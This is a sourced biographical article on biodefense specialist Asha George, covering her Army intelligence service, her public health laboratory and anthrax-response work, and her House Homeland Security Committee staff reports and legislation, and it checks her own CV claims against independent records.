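# Asha George's career: Army intelligence, congressional staff work and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense

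## Education and Army service, 1984 to 1997

Asha M. George is an American specialist in public health and security. She directs the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded body of former senior officials that has assessed US defenses against biological threats since 2014. Biodefense covers measures to prevent, detect, respond to and recover from biological attacks, laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks. Marquis Who's Who, in *Dr. Asha M. George*, describes the Commission's subject as "biological events that may threaten the U.S.", which could include pandemics as well as attacks.

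Most of the public record of George's early career comes from George herself. *Asha Mariam George, DrPH*, the curriculum vitae she filed as a witness for a House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on September 16, 2025 (the 2025 CV), lists her posts year by year over eighteen pages, along with her publications, talks and training courses. As a congressional witness, she had good reason to get dates and titles right, and where other records exist they mostly agree with hers. She also describes her work as "elite" and "record-breaking", but little outside the CV supports those descriptions.

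The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Asha M. George, DrPH*, the Atlantic Council's *Asha M. George* and Homeland Security Today's *Dr. Asha M. George* share a paragraph almost word for word, so they count as one source. (The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that now houses the Commission, describes George's work as practical and academic; the Commission's version also includes "political".) Healthcare Ready, a nonprofit on whose board she sat from 2016 to 2023, has a differently worded biography in *About us*. Marquis also has its own version, but its profiles generally draw on what their subjects supply.

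### Three degrees

George earned a Bachelor of Arts in natural sciences from Johns Hopkins University in May 1987. In May 1988 the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill awarded her a Master of Science in Public Health (MSPH), for which her field was parasitology and laboratory practice. Her last degree was a Doctor of Public Health (DrPH) in health policy, which she received from the University of Hawaii at Manoa in December 1997. The DrPH is a professional doctorate that trains people to run and shape public health programs more than to do laboratory research.

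George's Johns Hopkins degree was in natural sciences, not public health, according to her 2025 CV and biographies from the Commission, Marquis Who's Who and Healthcare Ready. Her formal training in public health began at Chapel Hill.

The sources differ slightly on the field of George's doctorate. She gives it as health policy, Marquis as public health policy, and Healthcare Ready as "Public Health Policy and Security Preparedness". Healthcare Ready's version probably adds the subject of her dissertation to the name of the degree. The biographies also mention Harvard University's National Preparedness Leadership Initiative, which George completed in August 2007; she lists no degree from it.

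### The Army, 1984 to 1992

From 1984 to 1987, George held an Army scholarship at Johns Hopkins and belonged to the university's Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which prepares students to become military officers. According to the 2025 CV, she went through parachute school at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in 1986. She received her first degree and her commission as a second lieutenant in 1987.

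George did her master's work at Chapel Hill as a newly commissioned officer, before starting active duty. Her final paper was titled "U.S. Army Role in Public Health Research and Infectious Disease Control". In 1988 she also worked as a laboratory technician at George Washington University, where she grew cells from amniotic fluid and arranged their chromosomes for genetic counseling. She then took the basic course for military intelligence officers at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, in 1988 and 1989.

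Her first post, in 1989, was deputy intelligence operations officer at Fort Bragg. George writes that she handled exercise logistics, briefings and training for an unnamed "elite intelligence element", and that she coordinated an imagery program in Panama before Operation Just Cause, the U.S. invasion that December. Army histories make the setting plausible. According to a U.S. Army account, the 525th Military Intelligence Brigade at Fort Bragg took part in the Panama operation, supplying analysis, intercepted signals and reports from human sources. Erin Thompson, in *319th MI Battalion Activated in Germany* (2023), lists the 319th Military Intelligence Battalion, part of that brigade, among the participants. Neither source mentions the imagery program, and George does not link this post to either unit.

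Her account is much easier to check from 1990, because she names her unit, the 319th. She served in it until she left the Army. Thompson, a staff historian at the Army's intelligence center, writes that after 1982 the battalion provided intelligence and special communications support to the XVIII Airborne Corps. A corps is made up of several divisions and their supporting brigades. The U.S. Army field manual in force at the time, *Corps Intelligence and Electronic Warfare Operations* (1987), describes such a battalion as working at and around corps headquarters rather than going out to find the enemy. Its people managed requests for intelligence, helped combine incoming reports into a single picture, guarded the facilities that held the most secret material, and ran the secure communications that linked the brigade to the divisions.

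George's first job there was battalion intelligence officer, or S2, at Fort Bragg and then in Saudi Arabia. The 319th supported fighting formations but did not maneuver itself. In such a unit, according to an Army manual in the Federation of American Scientists' collection, the S2 takes the intelligence estimate from the supported formation and works out which enemy actions could affect the unit. The S2 also handles the unit's own security. The Field Grade Leader's *Meet The Staff*, a guide for officers, lists personnel security, physical security and oversight of intelligence activities, and notes that clearances take time to acquire.

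According to her description, George wrote the battalion's combat intelligence summaries for Operation Desert Shield, the buildup in Saudi Arabia after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and for Operation Desert Storm, the war that followed in January 1991. She was also responsible for the battalion's physical security and military police operations. Under the 1987 manual, a battalion of this type had its own squad of military police to guard up to three secure facilities around the clock, which explains why an intelligence officer would have police duties.

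George writes in her 2025 CV that she "procured clearances for 700 soldiers in record-breaking three weeks" before the battalion deployed to the Gulf. She presumably means that she collected the applications and pushed them through, since an S2 does not normally decide who gets a clearance. The task is plausible, because a unit that handles secret intelligence needs cleared soldiers and the deployment came at short notice. The CV is the only source for the number of soldiers, the three weeks and the record.

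In 1991 she moved to B Company as a platoon leader, serving in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and later back at Fort Bragg. A platoon is the smallest unit that an officer ordinarily commands. Hers provided secure communications for the corps's commanding general and its Special Security Office, which controls access to the most sensitive intelligence. The closest match in the U.S. Army manual is the communications company, whose platoons ran message centers and encrypted links. One of those platoons had twelve radio teletypewriter sets, which send typed text by radio. Four stayed near corps headquarters, and the other eight went out with their crews, one each to four divisions, an armored cavalry regiment, a separate brigade and two other intelligence battalions. The platoon leader had to keep the whole network working with most of the sets away from headquarters. The manual describes a standard design,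 and the 319th may have departed from it in the desert, but a similar arrangement would explain how a headquarters communications platoon came to serve in two countries. It would also help explain why George describes herself as a "combat leader" in this post.

The general was Lt. Gen. Gary E. Luck. When the ground war opened on February 24, 1991, the coalition's line ran 300 miles west from the Persian Gulf, and Luck's corps held the western end, according to *One Hundred Hours*, a chapter of the Army's history of the war. He commanded three American divisions, a French division, an armored cavalry regiment and two aviation brigades. They were spread across open desert, and much of their communication was secret.

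Records from the time confirm the battalion's role, though they do not name George. The 525th MI Brigade's *Comander's Narrative Summary Sequence DS-158* (1996) is a daily report from March 9, 1991, shortly after the ceasefire, which the Army declassified five years later. In it, the brigade told corps headquarters that the 319th was still providing intelligence analysis and communications support to the corps's operations center and its main subordinate commands. The brigade repeated the sentence almost unchanged six days later in its *Commander's Narrative Summary Sequence DS-164* (1996), while some of its units were already preparing to go home. Both reports carry coordinates in northern Saudi Arabia, close to the Iraqi border. The historian who compiled the XVIII Airborne Corps chronology of the war warned that first daily situation reports are "rarely accurate in matters of detail".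 But an ongoing assignment reported twice in a week is less likely to be wrong than most details in such reports, and it agrees with what George wrote more than thirty years later.

NASAA's *319th Military Intelligence Battalion*, a lineage kept by a veterans' association, credits the battalion with two campaigns (the defense of Saudi Arabia and the liberation and defense of Kuwait) and a Meritorious Unit Commendation for Southwest Asia.

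Of George's own decorations, the Army Commendation Medal (1992) and two Army Achievement Medals (1991 and 1992) recognize what an individual did. The other three, the National Defense Service Medal, the Southwest Asia Service Medal and the Kuwait Liberation Medal, all date from 1991 and go to people who served in a given period or theater. Her Southwest Asia medal carries a bronze service star, which marks participation in a campaign and is distinct from the Bronze Star Medal, a higher award for heroism or merit. Marquis Who's Who lists the same medals, without dates. The Commission's description of her as "a decorated Desert Storm Veteran" refers to these decorations.

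George became a captain in 1992 and served as executive officer, the second in command, of the battalion's headquarters and service company. By her account, she made both captain and, in 1990, first lieutenant "ahead of peers." She had taken a course in special operations and low-intensity conflict in 1991, and she reports an award for her work as senior intelligence analyst in a joint special operations exercise. She left active duty in 1992 with an honorable discharge. Marquis Who's Who puts her service at four years, which fits the dates of 1988 to 1992 in her CV.

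### Health work in uniform and after

George stayed involved in public health after she became an intelligence officer. In her entry for 1991 she calls herself a subject matter expert on "combat-readiness vaccines", the immunizations that soldiers need before they can deploy. She does not say which vaccines, or whether she advised commanders, taught soldiers or wrote guidance, so the entry is better evidence of an interest than of an accomplishment. She had a master's degree in parasitology and laboratory practice, an unusual background for someone in charge of a communications platoon. In 1992 she designed and started a health and wellness program for the whole brigade.

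Her first civilian post after the Army was at Ricards International, a firm in Silver Spring, Maryland, where in 1993 she supervised a nationwide health information service for the federal Agency for Health Care Policy and Research. By 1994 she was a graduate and teaching assistant at the University of Hawaii in Honolulu. She coordinated two federally funded projects, one on the health of federal employees at work and the other on drug abuse in the community, and helped teach courses on health administration and on culture and community. The second project led to a 1995 report on illicit drug use in Honolulu and the state, which she wrote with D. W. Wood for the National Institute on Drug Abuse.

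George later studied post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in veterans of the war. PTSD is a lasting condition that can follow a terrifying event, with intrusive memories, avoidance and a constant state of alarm. She presented "Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in Desert Storm Veterans" at the American Public Health Association's annual meeting in 1994, and a paper on the same subject, labeled "Qualitative Study", in 1995. A qualitative study usually draws on interviews or written accounts, and can show how people describe an illness but not how common it is. George lists both papers as published abstracts, with no full article after them.

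Larger teams were already studying the question. A Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) report on returning Gulf War troops includes a survey by Jessica Wolfe and colleagues at the National Center for PTSD in Boston, and an evaluation, debriefing and treatment program that Patricia Sutker and colleagues ran in New Orleans. The two conference papers George wrote as a doctoral student were a small contribution by comparison, but she had experience most researchers lacked because she had served in the same war.

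In 1996 and 1997 George was back in Washington as a program analyst at the Association of Schools of Public Health, so she probably finished her doctorate at a distance. She studied how well public health students communicate and work in teams across disciplines, and in 1997 she and J. M. Michael wrote the resulting report for the US Public Health Service.

Her dissertation was on a different subject, the security preparedness of American private voluntary organizations. These are nonprofit groups that do relief and development work abroad, often in places where the local authorities cannot protect them, and "security" here means the safety of the groups and their people. The education section of her 2025 CV gives the title as "Dead or Ready? Security Preparedness for American Private Voluntary Organizations Working Overseas". Among her publications, she lists it as "Security Preparedness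 Among American Private Voluntary Organizations Working Overseas", with a 1997 copyright and the imprint of UMI, which reproduced and sold American dissertations.

A few others had studied the problem. For *Crisis Planning Management for the International Organization*, Quarles (1988) surveyed more than 500 American missionaries living overseas, and also used interviews and site visits to draw up guidelines for crisis planning. George came to the subject from the military, where she had been responsible for the physical security of a battalion on its way to a war. In 1995 she had also taken a Defense Department course in humanitarian support operations. Her CV gives no method or findings for the dissertation, so the title shows what she chose to study and little more. It was a health policy thesis about whether aid workers were ready for danger, and neither version of the title mentions disease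 or biological weapons. George lists no civilian job in biodefense up to the end of 1997.

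## Public-health laboratories and bioterrorism preparedness, 1998 to 2007

George moved into vaccination policy in 1998, after four years as an Army intelligence officer and several more in health information, teaching and research. She directed the National Coalition for Adult Immunization for the National Foundation for Infectious Diseases in Bethesda, Maryland. By George's account, she was the main contact between the coalition's members, the foundation, its funders and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Marquis Who's Who also lists the foundation as an employer.

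George gave two talks at CDC's national immunization conference in 1999. One was about vaccinating more high-risk adults against influenza and pneumococcal disease. The other, "Don't Ask, Don't Tell, Don't Vaccinate", was about barriers to adult immunization. The Health Care Financing Administration, which then ran Medicare, gave her an award for immunization work the same year.

Also in 1999, she sat on a Defense Department task force on adverse events after anthrax vaccination. The armed forces were vaccinating their people because an enemy might use anthrax as a weapon. She gives no details of the task force's work, but her role on it is the clearest link between her vaccine work and her next job, which was about bioterrorism.

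### Building the Laboratory Response Network

In 1999 George became director of emergency preparedness and response at the Washington-based Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL), which represents the government laboratories that test for infectious disease and environmental hazards. She set up and managed its programs on biological and chemical terrorism and coordinated what she calls the "technical aspects" of the Laboratory Response Network, the US network of laboratories that test samples for suspected biological and chemical agents.

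CDC's *The Laboratory Response Network* traces the network to a 1995 directive in which President Clinton gave federal agencies specific counterterrorism missions. *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism*, by CDC scientists Perkins, Popovic and Yeskey (2002), points to a workshop that CDC held in August 1998 with health departments, professional organizations and the Defense and Justice Departments. A working group there recommended the network, as did CDC and APHL, which then had a different name. The network began operating in August 1999. George joined APHL that year, so other people had probably settled the basic design before she arrived.

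Most state laboratories could not run rapid molecular tests for the likely bioterrorism agents, according to CDC's *Improving the Public Health Laboratory Infrastructure* (2007). Of these, the ones that could test at all had to grow the organism first, which takes longer. In a 1998 APHL survey, only 12 of the 38 states that replied had a laboratory at Biosafety Level 3, the containment standard for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease.

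The network divided the work among four levels of laboratory, from A at the bottom to D at the top. Hinrichs and Sambol (2000), who worked at Nebraska's public health laboratory, explained the system to the state's hospitals in *Role of NPHL in Responding to Bioterrorism*. If a hospital grew an unfamiliar bacterium from a sick patient, its own level A laboratory would try to rule out the dangerous agents. If it could not, it would send the organism to a level B or C laboratory, usually a state-run one.

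A level B laboratory could confirm what the organism was, for example by using antibodies that glow when they attach to a particular bacterium, or viruses that infect only certain bacteria. Level C laboratories worked under tighter containment and added molecular and animal tests. Level D, CDC's own maximum-containment laboratory, made the definitive identification. CDC later called the hospital laboratories "sentinel" laboratories and the confirming ones "reference" laboratories. According to CDC's *Facts About the Laboratory Response Network*, state laboratory directors decide which public health laboratories should join the network, and a reference laboratory has to show that its tests are accurate.

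On March 30, 2000, someone found a jar of white powder in Lincoln, Nebraska. A county health official thought the powder was almost certainly harmless, but everyone treated it as a real threat. Health officials kept passengers on a city bus while deciding what to do, then told them to shower and wash their clothes separately. FBI agents took the jar to the state laboratory in Omaha, which Hinrichs and Sambol describe as a level B/C facility, so it could test for anthrax without waiting for CDC in Atlanta.

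Much of the technical work went into making sure that a positive result in Omaha meant the same thing as a positive result in Atlanta, which the system needed in order to work. According to Perkins and colleagues, scientists validated tests for the most dangerous agents, sometimes rebuilding them from older methods, and wrote them into standard manuals. CDC made the reagents, the materials the tests use up, and sent them to the member laboratories. In the fall and winter of 2000, CDC trained state scientists to identify the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague and tularemia.

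George does not say which parts of this she handled. CDC did most of the laboratory science, and APHL was well placed to distribute the methods and supplies to its members. In 2000, she and Scott J. Becker, an APHL colleague, wrote a report titled "Actions Speak Louder Than Words: Responsiveness and Protocol Use", so she was probably checking whether laboratories followed the protocols.

### The FBI and the case for laboratories

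The jar in Lincoln also shows why the FBI mattered, since a powder like that may be both a health hazard and evidence. Doctors need a fast answer to treat people, while prosecutors need one that will stand up in court. Ostrowsky (2006), in *Moving Forward in Food Safety & Defense*, later summarized the rule that federal judges consider whether a technique can be tested, has been peer reviewed, has a known error rate and is generally accepted by scientists. A network in which every laboratory used the same validated test was more likely to meet both needs.

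George's CV lists the FBI among the "non-traditional partnerships" she developed, and there is good evidence for this elsewhere. In November 2000 she presented a paper to the American Public Health Association with Becker and two members of the FBI's Hazardous Materials Response Unit, Douglas Anders and R. Scott Decker. The abstract gives her address at APHL, which also confirms her job there. The FBI gave her a certificate of appreciation in 2001. She built on an existing relationship, since CDC counts the FBI and APHL as the network's founding partners.

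The paper is also the best surviving record of her views at the time. George, Becker and colleagues (2000), in *Public health laboratory infrastructure*, argued that the response to a biological or chemical attack depends on ordinary public health services, above all on how fast a laboratory can detect the agent. They concluded that preparing laboratories for terrorism would improve public health as a whole. They also warned that poor communication between laboratories and epidemiologists, who trace how a disease spreads, "severely inhibits" a response. They wanted health officials and the police to investigate jointly so that neither would have to wait for the other.

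CDC was making much the same case. Its director, Jeffrey Koplan, had said in 1999 that the laboratories and communications needed against bioterrorism are the same ones that detect natural outbreaks. The argument is persuasive for laboratories, because better equipment lets them test for more than anthrax. When SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, appeared in 2003, the network developed tests and offered them to its members, according to CDC's *Examples of the Laboratory Response Network (LRN) in Action* (2012). By 2007, 46 states had at least one network laboratory at Biosafety Level 3.

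But the 2000 abstract has no figures, and all four authors worked for organizations that had helped found the network. One of their lessons, that informing elected officials about the network "always results in increased support", is more a lobbyist's observation than a finding. Much of the later growth was probably due more to the anthrax letters than to briefings.

### The anthrax letters

No powder had been found when Larry Bush, an infectious disease physician in Palm Beach County, Florida, recognized the first case as possible anthrax and alerted the county health department. The state laboratory in Jacksonville made the first laboratory confirmation, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). On October 4, 2001, state officials and CDC confirmed the case, the first of inhalational anthrax in the United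 States in more than 25 years. Within two days, investigators had found spores at the patient's workplace.

Someone had mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two U.S. senators. Twenty-two people in four states and Washington, D.C., developed anthrax and five died, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency.

Laboratories then had to deal with a frightened public as well as the real letters. New York City's laboratory received its first letter containing anthrax on October 12, when NBC News turned one over. Thousands of samples followed, including far more from objects and surfaces than the city had planned for. In Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011), Sara Beatrice, who worked at the laboratory, recalled coffee tables from a department store, suitcases from the airport and rolled-up dollar bills.

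Nationally, the network's laboratories processed more than 121,700 specimens, most of them environmental, during the acute phase of the outbreak. According to Perkins and colleagues, public health laboratories outside CDC tested 84,000 (69 percent), the Defense Department tested 30,200 (25 percent) and CDC tested 7,500 (6 percent). Without the other laboratories, CDC would have had about sixteen times as many specimens to test. Perkins and colleagues find it "difficult to imagine" handling the surge without the network. They worked for CDC and were judging its own program with its own unpublished data, but the division of the work makes their conclusion hard to dispute.

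These totals measure volume, not how quickly or accurately the laboratories worked. Only CDC and a few other advanced laboratories had real-time PCR, a fast test that copies and detects an organism's DNA. CDC later said a PCR result usually took three to five hours.

The FBI and local police needed far fewer samples for the criminal case. Between October 12 and November 14 they collected four envelopes, 17 clinical samples and 106 environmental samples along the routes the mail had taken. Law enforcement and public health agencies did cooperate in the way George had been promoting. FBI liaisons joined some public health teams, health officials joined some FBI teams, and CDC posted a senior epidemiologist to FBI headquarters.

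The worst mistake of the response was that officials did not realize in time that contaminated envelopes could endanger the people who sorted them. Four employees at the Brentwood mail facility in Washington fell ill as a result, and two died. Postal workers in Florida and New York had not become sick, and experts had thought powder in an envelope was unlikely to contaminate so much air. More laboratory testing capacity would not by itself have corrected that assumption.

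It is not clear whether George was still at APHL in October 2001. Her 2025 CV lists 2001 as both the end of that job and the start of the next, without months. The award and the FBI certificate she received that year have no months either. She was certainly there in late 2000, when CDC was training the state laboratories, so she had a part in the preparations even if she had left before the letters arrived. It is harder to judge how large that part was, because neither Perkins and colleagues nor CDC mention her in their accounts of how the network began.

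### From grants to homeland security research

George next worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), where she was senior program officer for biological programs until 2003. The media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn launched NTI in 2001, and it described its purpose as reducing the threat from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. George had run programs at APHL, and at NTI she also helped decide which programs to fund. She developed grant strategies, looked for suitable recipients and found other donors to share the cost.

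Margaret Hamburg, a physician who had held senior posts at New York City's health department and the US Department of Health and Human Services, headed the biological program. NTI names her as its founding vice president for biological programs. George reports that she herself served as acting vice president, but gives no dates. She presumably filled in while Hamburg was away or busy with other work. Hamburg later ran the Food and Drug Administration and then joined the Commission that George directs.

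George also began to speak to audiences outside public health. In 2002 and 2003 she gave talks on security or bioterrorism in Ottawa, London and Stockholm, and at a seminar for parliament in Bern. She reviewed papers for the journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*. In 2002 she took a course called "Understanding Congress", five years before she went to work in Congress.

In 2003 she moved to Analytic Services (ANSER) in Arlington, Virginia. *Sustainable Solutions for Homeland Security* (2003), a Kansas State University lecture notice, describes ANSER as an independent nonprofit that researches national and transnational issues. ANSER had set up its Institute for Homeland Security in April 2001, five months before the September 11 attacks. According to the institute's *About the Institute*, it taught executives, held workshops for policymakers and published an online journal and a weekly newsletter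 with 13,000 subscribers. George writes that, as managing director, she was in charge of all the institute's research, education, international work and communications.

Her other job at ANSER was at the similarly named but separate Homeland Security Institute. It was the first federally funded research and development center at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which paid for it while an outside organization ran it. DHS chose ANSER as the operator in April 2004, according to the department's *Analytic Services Incorporated (ANSER) Named to Operate the Homeland Security Institute* (2004). George managed the institute's Threats Division, which studied security trends and possible future threats. She left in 2005, so she cannot have held that job for much more than a year and a half. The division's subject was wider than biology, but the two papers she wrote for ANSER in 2004 were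 close to her earlier interests. One was about biological attacks and attacks on agriculture, and the other was titled "Testing Here, Investigations There – Efforts to Prosecute Everywhere".

From 2005 to 2007 George was director of public health security at DFI International in Washington. According to her CV, the only source for this post, she did policy research and analysis and gave technical support to people in biodefense, intelligence, law enforcement and emergency response. She names no clients or projects, but lists two publications for *USA Today* in 2006: a featured case study on pandemic flu, and a set of case studies on disease and society for schools and colleges.

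Her work on threats to food is better documented. George lists herself as a featured speaker at a conference on the subject that the University of Minnesota held in April 2006. "The Public Health Tesseract: Managing the Multiplicative Threat" (George, 2007) appeared in the university's law and science journal beside papers from the conference. A tesseract is the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube.

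Other speakers at the conference discussed problems George had worked on at APHL. Mark Wilson of the FBI recommended exercises that put harmless substitute agents through the laboratory system to find its weak points. Ostrowsky reports that Arthur Liang, who directed CDC's food safety office, said recent preparedness funding had not necessarily improved training or resources in the counties, where most investigations of foodborne illness begin. This is a problem for the argument George and her colleagues had made in 2000, because better state laboratories are of limited use if nobody at the county level notices an outbreak and sends them a sample.

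## House Homeland Security Committee staff and DHS contracting, 2007 to 2016

In 2007 George left consulting to join the senior professional staff of the House Committee on Homeland Security, which writes legislation for DHS and checks how the department uses its money and powers. Professional staff are policy specialists who draft bills, prepare hearings and investigate agencies. Each party has its own staff, and the majority staff do more to shape the agenda because members of their party chair the committee and subcommittees.

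George worked for the Democrats, who held the majority. The committee had 19 Democrats and 15 Republicans in March 2008 (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2008), and its 2009 list shows 21 Democrats and 13 Republicans. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi chaired the committee. George's subcommittee dealt with emerging threats, cybersecurity, and science and technology. Jim Langevin of Rhode Island chaired it first, and Yvette Clarke of New York had taken over by 2009.

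The Congressional Directory's *Committees of the House* (2009) is independent evidence for this job. It lists George as one of two senior professional staff members on the majority side in December 2009. It does not assign her to a subcommittee, but The Org's profile of her as an International Spy Museum board member names the same subcommittee as her 2025 CV.

By her own account, George led oversight of DHS's work against weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological). She says she also covered the department's Office of Health Affairs, the health and safety work of its immigration and customs agencies, antiquities smuggling, and "tactical medicine", or medical care during police operations. In her first two years, she took courses for congressional staff on the legislative process and the federal budget.

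### Two staff reports

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Public Health, Safety, and Security for Mass Gatherings* (2008), the first of the two reports George claims from these years, was about protecting large crowds. Thompson asked the majority staff to study a range of events, observe how organizers and officials dealt with threats, and identify where more federal help would be useful. Staff from both parties visited the sites of the 2008 party conventions, two NASCAR tracks and the site of a papal Mass in Washington. They talked to police, bomb squads, ambulance crews, health officials and private security companies.

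Federal help depended heavily on whether the president or the Secretary of Homeland Security had designated an event a National Special Security Event. For designated events, such as party conventions, the Secret Service leads security planning and brings federal money and personnel. A car race or music festival can draw a crowd the size of a small city for several days without that support. The staff concluded that organizers of these other events needed help with biological threats, planning, and sharing information and resources.

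The section on biological threats is closest to George's earlier work. The staff reasoned that an infectious agent would probably make more people ill at an event lasting several days, because so many people stay close together. They also expected some local health departments to struggle to respond. They recommended checking health data for unusual patterns and developing more reliable biological detectors. They also wanted health professionals to work in fusion centers, the state offices where police and other agencies pool information about threats.

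The visits gave the staff a good idea of what organizers thought they lacked, but five sites could not show how well the country as a whole would cope with an attack. SecurityInfoWatch's *Thompson Releases Report on Security for Mass Gatherings* (2008), a reprint of the committee's press release, counts 30 recommendations in the report. The report got attention in Congress, where the full committee held a hearing on July 9, 2008, and the committee's prepared statement describes the site visits and the report. The witness list, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Challenge of Protecting Mass Gatherings in a Post-9/11 World* (2008), includes two DHS officials, an emergency physician and the head of security at the Mall of America, an odd choice because the staff had left shopping malls out of their study.

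The second report was the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Getting Beyond Getting Ready for Pandemic Influenza* (2009). Thompson and Langevin told the staff to examine federal preparations, find the weaknesses and propose remedies. The staff held meetings from May 2007 to October 2008 and drew on hearings in Washington and Providence. The title came from Peter Ginaitt, who ran emergency preparedness for a hospital network in Rhode Island. He said that he had to scrounge for extra supplies and that "we need to get beyond getting ready."

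The Bush White House issued a national strategy in 2005 and a plan for carrying it out in 2006. By late 2008 it was reporting that agencies had completed the vast majority of the plan's tasks. The staff found that agencies at first had no way to mark a task as ongoing, so they reported continuing work as complete. The White House later added an "ongoing" category but did not correct the earlier answers, which made the totals impossible to compare. This is one of the report's best criticisms because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the plan.

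The staff's criticism of federal departments' pandemic planning is weaker. All the states and territories had written pandemic plans, but only a few federal departments had posted theirs on the government's pandemic website. The staff inferred that most of the others were unprepared, though they acknowledged that some might have had unpublished plans. They objected to such secrecy as well.

They also criticized DHS's National Biosurveillance Integration Center, which was supposed to combine disease data from 12 agencies so that officials could spot outbreaks early. The center had only eight memoranda of understanding and was receiving too little data. The staff blamed this partly on poor management by the Office of Health Affairs, one of the offices George oversaw.

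The medical sections covered what to do before a vaccine existed. With the methods of the time, production would take almost six months after scientists isolated the virus. Until then, people would have to rely on measures such as washing their hands, wearing masks properly and keeping their distance. The staff wanted hospitals to decide in advance how to ration care, the White House to take charge again, and Congress to pay for an annual national exercise. They also proposed monitoring the health of US government personnel at embassies abroad and in federal buildings at home to detect disease early.

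The report was both an investigation and a partisan document. Thompson and Langevin released it on January 14, 2009, six days before Barack Obama took office. The staff blamed the Bush administration for most of the problems and said the new administration was "ideally positioned" to fix them. The House Committee on Homeland Security's press release, *Nation Not Ready for Pan Flu* (2009), cites sixteen weaknesses and fifteen recommendations.

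George writes that both reports "resulted in full committee hearings." That is fair for the first, but the committee would probably have held the pandemic hearing without the second report. That hearing, House Committee on Homeland Security's *Beyond Readiness* (2009), took place on July 29, 2009, more than six months after the report, when a new H1N1 influenza was already spreading. One witness, Bernice Steinhardt of GAO, drew on 12 reports and four earlier testimonies in *Influenza Pandemic* (2009) and also found gaps in the government's planning.

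Both reports credit the majority staff as a group, so the source for George's authorship is her 2025 CV. Her claim is credible because the reports covered her subjects, and she lists a 2008 talk at a NASCAR security meeting with the same title as the first report.

### The WMD Prevention and Preparedness Act

George also calls herself the "primary author" of the WMD Prevention and Preparedness Act of 2010 (H.R. 5498), a bill that grew out of the work of an earlier commission, separate from the one she now directs. A 2007 law authorized that earlier body, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's background paper, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction Prevention and Preparedness Act of 2010* (2010). Former senators Bob Graham, a Democrat, and Jim Talent, a Republican, led the commission. In their December 2008 report,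 *World at Risk*, they concluded that the United States was doing too little about biological weapons and bioterrorism. In January 2010 they graded the government's progress, giving it an F for preparing for a biological attack and Congress another F for failing to reform its own oversight of security.

Bill Pascrell, a New Jersey Democrat, and Peter King of New York, the committee's senior Republican, had been working on legislation since early 2009. Graham and Talent testified about it in April 2010. Pascrell introduced the bill on June 10. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 5498* (2010) lists King, Thompson, Clarke and Daniel Lungren, a California Republican, as the first cosponsors.

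In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *H.R. 5498, the WMD Prevention and Preparedness Act of 2010* (2010), the majority staff explained the bill section by section and linked most provisions to numbered recommendations in *World at Risk*. Much of the bill was about laboratories that handle the most dangerous biological agents. DHS would bring together federal agencies, universities, companies and others to negotiate new security rules, which the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture would enforce through inspections. DHS would receive a list of every place that held these agents, and could give grants to nonprofit, academic and government laboratories to improve their security.

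Other provisions covered detection and response:

- DHS would assess the risk of bioterrorism every two years.
- BioWatch, the department's program of biological detectors, would have a basis in law.
- Federal agencies could pay state and local members of the Laboratory Response Network for testing.
- DHS would make training available to police and health officials for joint investigations of suspected attacks.
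- The biosurveillance center would move from the Office of Health Affairs to DHS's intelligence office.
- The Department of Health and Human Services would write a national strategy for getting medicines to people after an attack.

Several of the bill's provisions closely match George's earlier work, although the bill names only its sponsors, not the staff who drafted it, and the summary is unsigned. She had helped build the Laboratory Response Network and spoke at its national conference in 2009. In 2000 she had argued for joint investigations by health officials and the police. The 2009 pandemic report had criticized the Office of Health Affairs for its handling of the biosurveillance center, which the bill would have taken away from the office. George was also one of the committee's two senior professional staff members on the majority side while the bill was being prepared.

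So she probably wrote much of it, but "primary author" is best understood as the lead drafter on the staff, since many of the ideas came from the WMD commission. The summary links all three of those provisions to the commission's recommendations. On the day Pascrell introduced the bill, Graham and Talent (2010) wrote in *Comments from the Chair and Vice Chair* that they had "worked closely with the committee and staff". A Senate bill with the same name also dated from 2009.

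The bill moved quickly at first. The subcommittee held a hearing on June 15, and the full committee approved an amended version 26 to 0 on June 23. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 5498 WMD Prevention and Preparedness Act of 2010* (2010) estimated that the bill would authorize $565 million in spending from 2011 to 2015.

Five other House committees also had a claim to review the bill because it gave duties to so many departments. According to ProPublica's list of actions, four released it, but Energy and Commerce received extensions until December 3 and then December 17. LegiScan's *US HB5498* records that the bill reached the House calendar on December 22, 2010, and died when the Congress ended. The WMD commission had complained about how Congress organized its oversight of security, and a bill based on its recommendations seems to have suffered from the same problem.

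The Senate counterpart, S. 1649, got no further. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs issued its report, *WMD Prevention and Preparedness Act of 2009* (2010), on December 17, when there was almost no time left for a vote. The report included dissenting views from the minority.

The House Committee on Homeland Security claimed some influence. Its press list, *Emerging Threats*, includes a July 2010 headline that an executive order on biological threats "mirrors" the bill. The resemblance may only mean that the White House and the committee had read the same recommendations. Pascrell and King tried again with a new version in June 2011, according to the committee Democrats' *Legislation Introduced to Help Guard Against a WMD Attack in the* (2011). The committee approved that bill too, but it did not become law, and by then George had left.

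### Staff director, 2010 to 2011

In 2010 George became staff director of the Subcommittee on Intelligence, Information Sharing, and Terrorism Risk Assessment. A subcommittee staff director manages the agenda and the employees for the chair, then Jane Harman, a California Democrat. George lists DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, its National Operations Center and the Secret Service as the bodies she was responsible for overseeing. The job returned her to intelligence, the field she had worked in as an Army officer.

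George cannot have held the job for long. The printed record of a hearing on September 29, 2010 (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2011) still lists Michael Blinde as the subcommittee's staff director, so she probably took over in the last three months of that year.

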